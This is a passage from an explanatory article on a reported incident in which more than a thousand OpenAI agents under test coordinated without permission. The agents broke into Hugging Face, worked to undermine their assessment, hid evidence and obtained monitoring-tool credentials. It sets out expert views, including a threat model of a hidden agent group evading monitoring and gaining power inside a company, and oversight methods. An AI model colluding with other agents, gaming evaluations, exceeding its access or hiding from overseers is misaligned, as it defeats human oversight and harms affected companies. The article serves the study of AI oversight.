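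OpenAI could, in principle, keep the teamwork it wants and eliminate the rest. But it believes that training for authorised teamwork led to the unauthorised message boards. If so, every improvement in useful teamwork might also strengthen the unwanted behaviour, and people might have to give up some of the benefits of teamwork to remove that behaviour.

Barnett's prediction that people will pull back is also weaker if the harm falls on someone else. OpenAI benefits from more capable teams, while Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in. According to California's lawsuit, the repairs occupied Hugging Face's security team for two weeks. A company that considers only the harm to itself will pull back less than it should, especially if it expects its rivals to carry on. California wants the court to make OpenAI remedy the danger and pay penalties, which would shift some of the burden back to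 the company. OpenAI objected in a statement that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

### An early correction or a last warning

Much of what happened fits Barnett's view. The agents coordinated clumsily, never achieved their goal and did limited harm. Hugging Face said the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the tests. OpenAI then shut down the models responsible, let outsiders investigate and changed its procedures, while the systems were still weak enough for people to survive their mistakes.

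Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, is much more pessimistic. In a post giving her personal views, she calls the incident a major warning and suggests that it might be the last. Six months earlier, a typical publicly known case of cheating was a single agent altering a test so that it would pass. In July, more than a thousand agents spent days looking for ways to undermine their assessment and hide the evidence. Compared with the earlier cases, she says, this feels like more than half of the way to a full AI takeover that starts inside an AI company.

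Cotra expects that within about six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group running inside such a company. The group could then interfere with monitoring, recruit newer models and gain power as the company handed over more of its work. Governments and armed forces might eventually depend on systems the group controlled. Her six-month estimate covers only the first of these steps. "More than half of the way" is also an impression rather than a measurement, and the remaining steps could be much harder than those already taken.

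She worries most about how little the July agents tried to hide from people. She thinks they could easily have been stealthier if they had aimed to fool human investigators instead of the scorer. Later groups of agents might try to fool people, and companies might play down what they find, so she isn't sure people will get another warning this clear.

The events of 19 July give some support to both sides. Agents gained access to 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the tool that monitored its systems, which might have been very useful to agents that wanted to stay hidden. But the tool had already raised an alert that day, and OpenAI began stopping the tests about three hours after the agents got the credentials.

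One case cannot settle the disagreement. We now know that more than a thousand agents can coordinate for days inside a leading AI company before the people in charge understand it, and that the company can shut them down afterwards. But we can't infer from this case how soon people would notice agents that were hiding from them, or whether agents with longer-term goals would be as easy to stop. OpenAI's slow response may also reflect habits that other companies don't share. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models also broke into real systems during tests, but we can't judge from that alone how well either company would spot a large group of agents working together.

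A period without incidents would also not necessarily show that the corrections had worked, because the agents might be hiding their coordination. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's agents are still coordinating without permission. If such agents never hid and would cause a visible incident in nine months out of ten, one month without an incident should lower the overseer's estimate to about 4%. If there were instead a 50% chance that such agents were hiding perfectly, the same month should lower the estimate only to about 19%.

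Overseers can learn more by searching for coordination than by waiting for it to become apparent. They could stage violations to see whether the monitors catch them, though violations by a capable group of AI systems might be harder to catch. They could also let outsiders examine the models and records. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that OpenAI has begun a pilot programme giving four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to its experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo Research will look for models that hide unwanted behaviour. It may study only models and periods of training agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.
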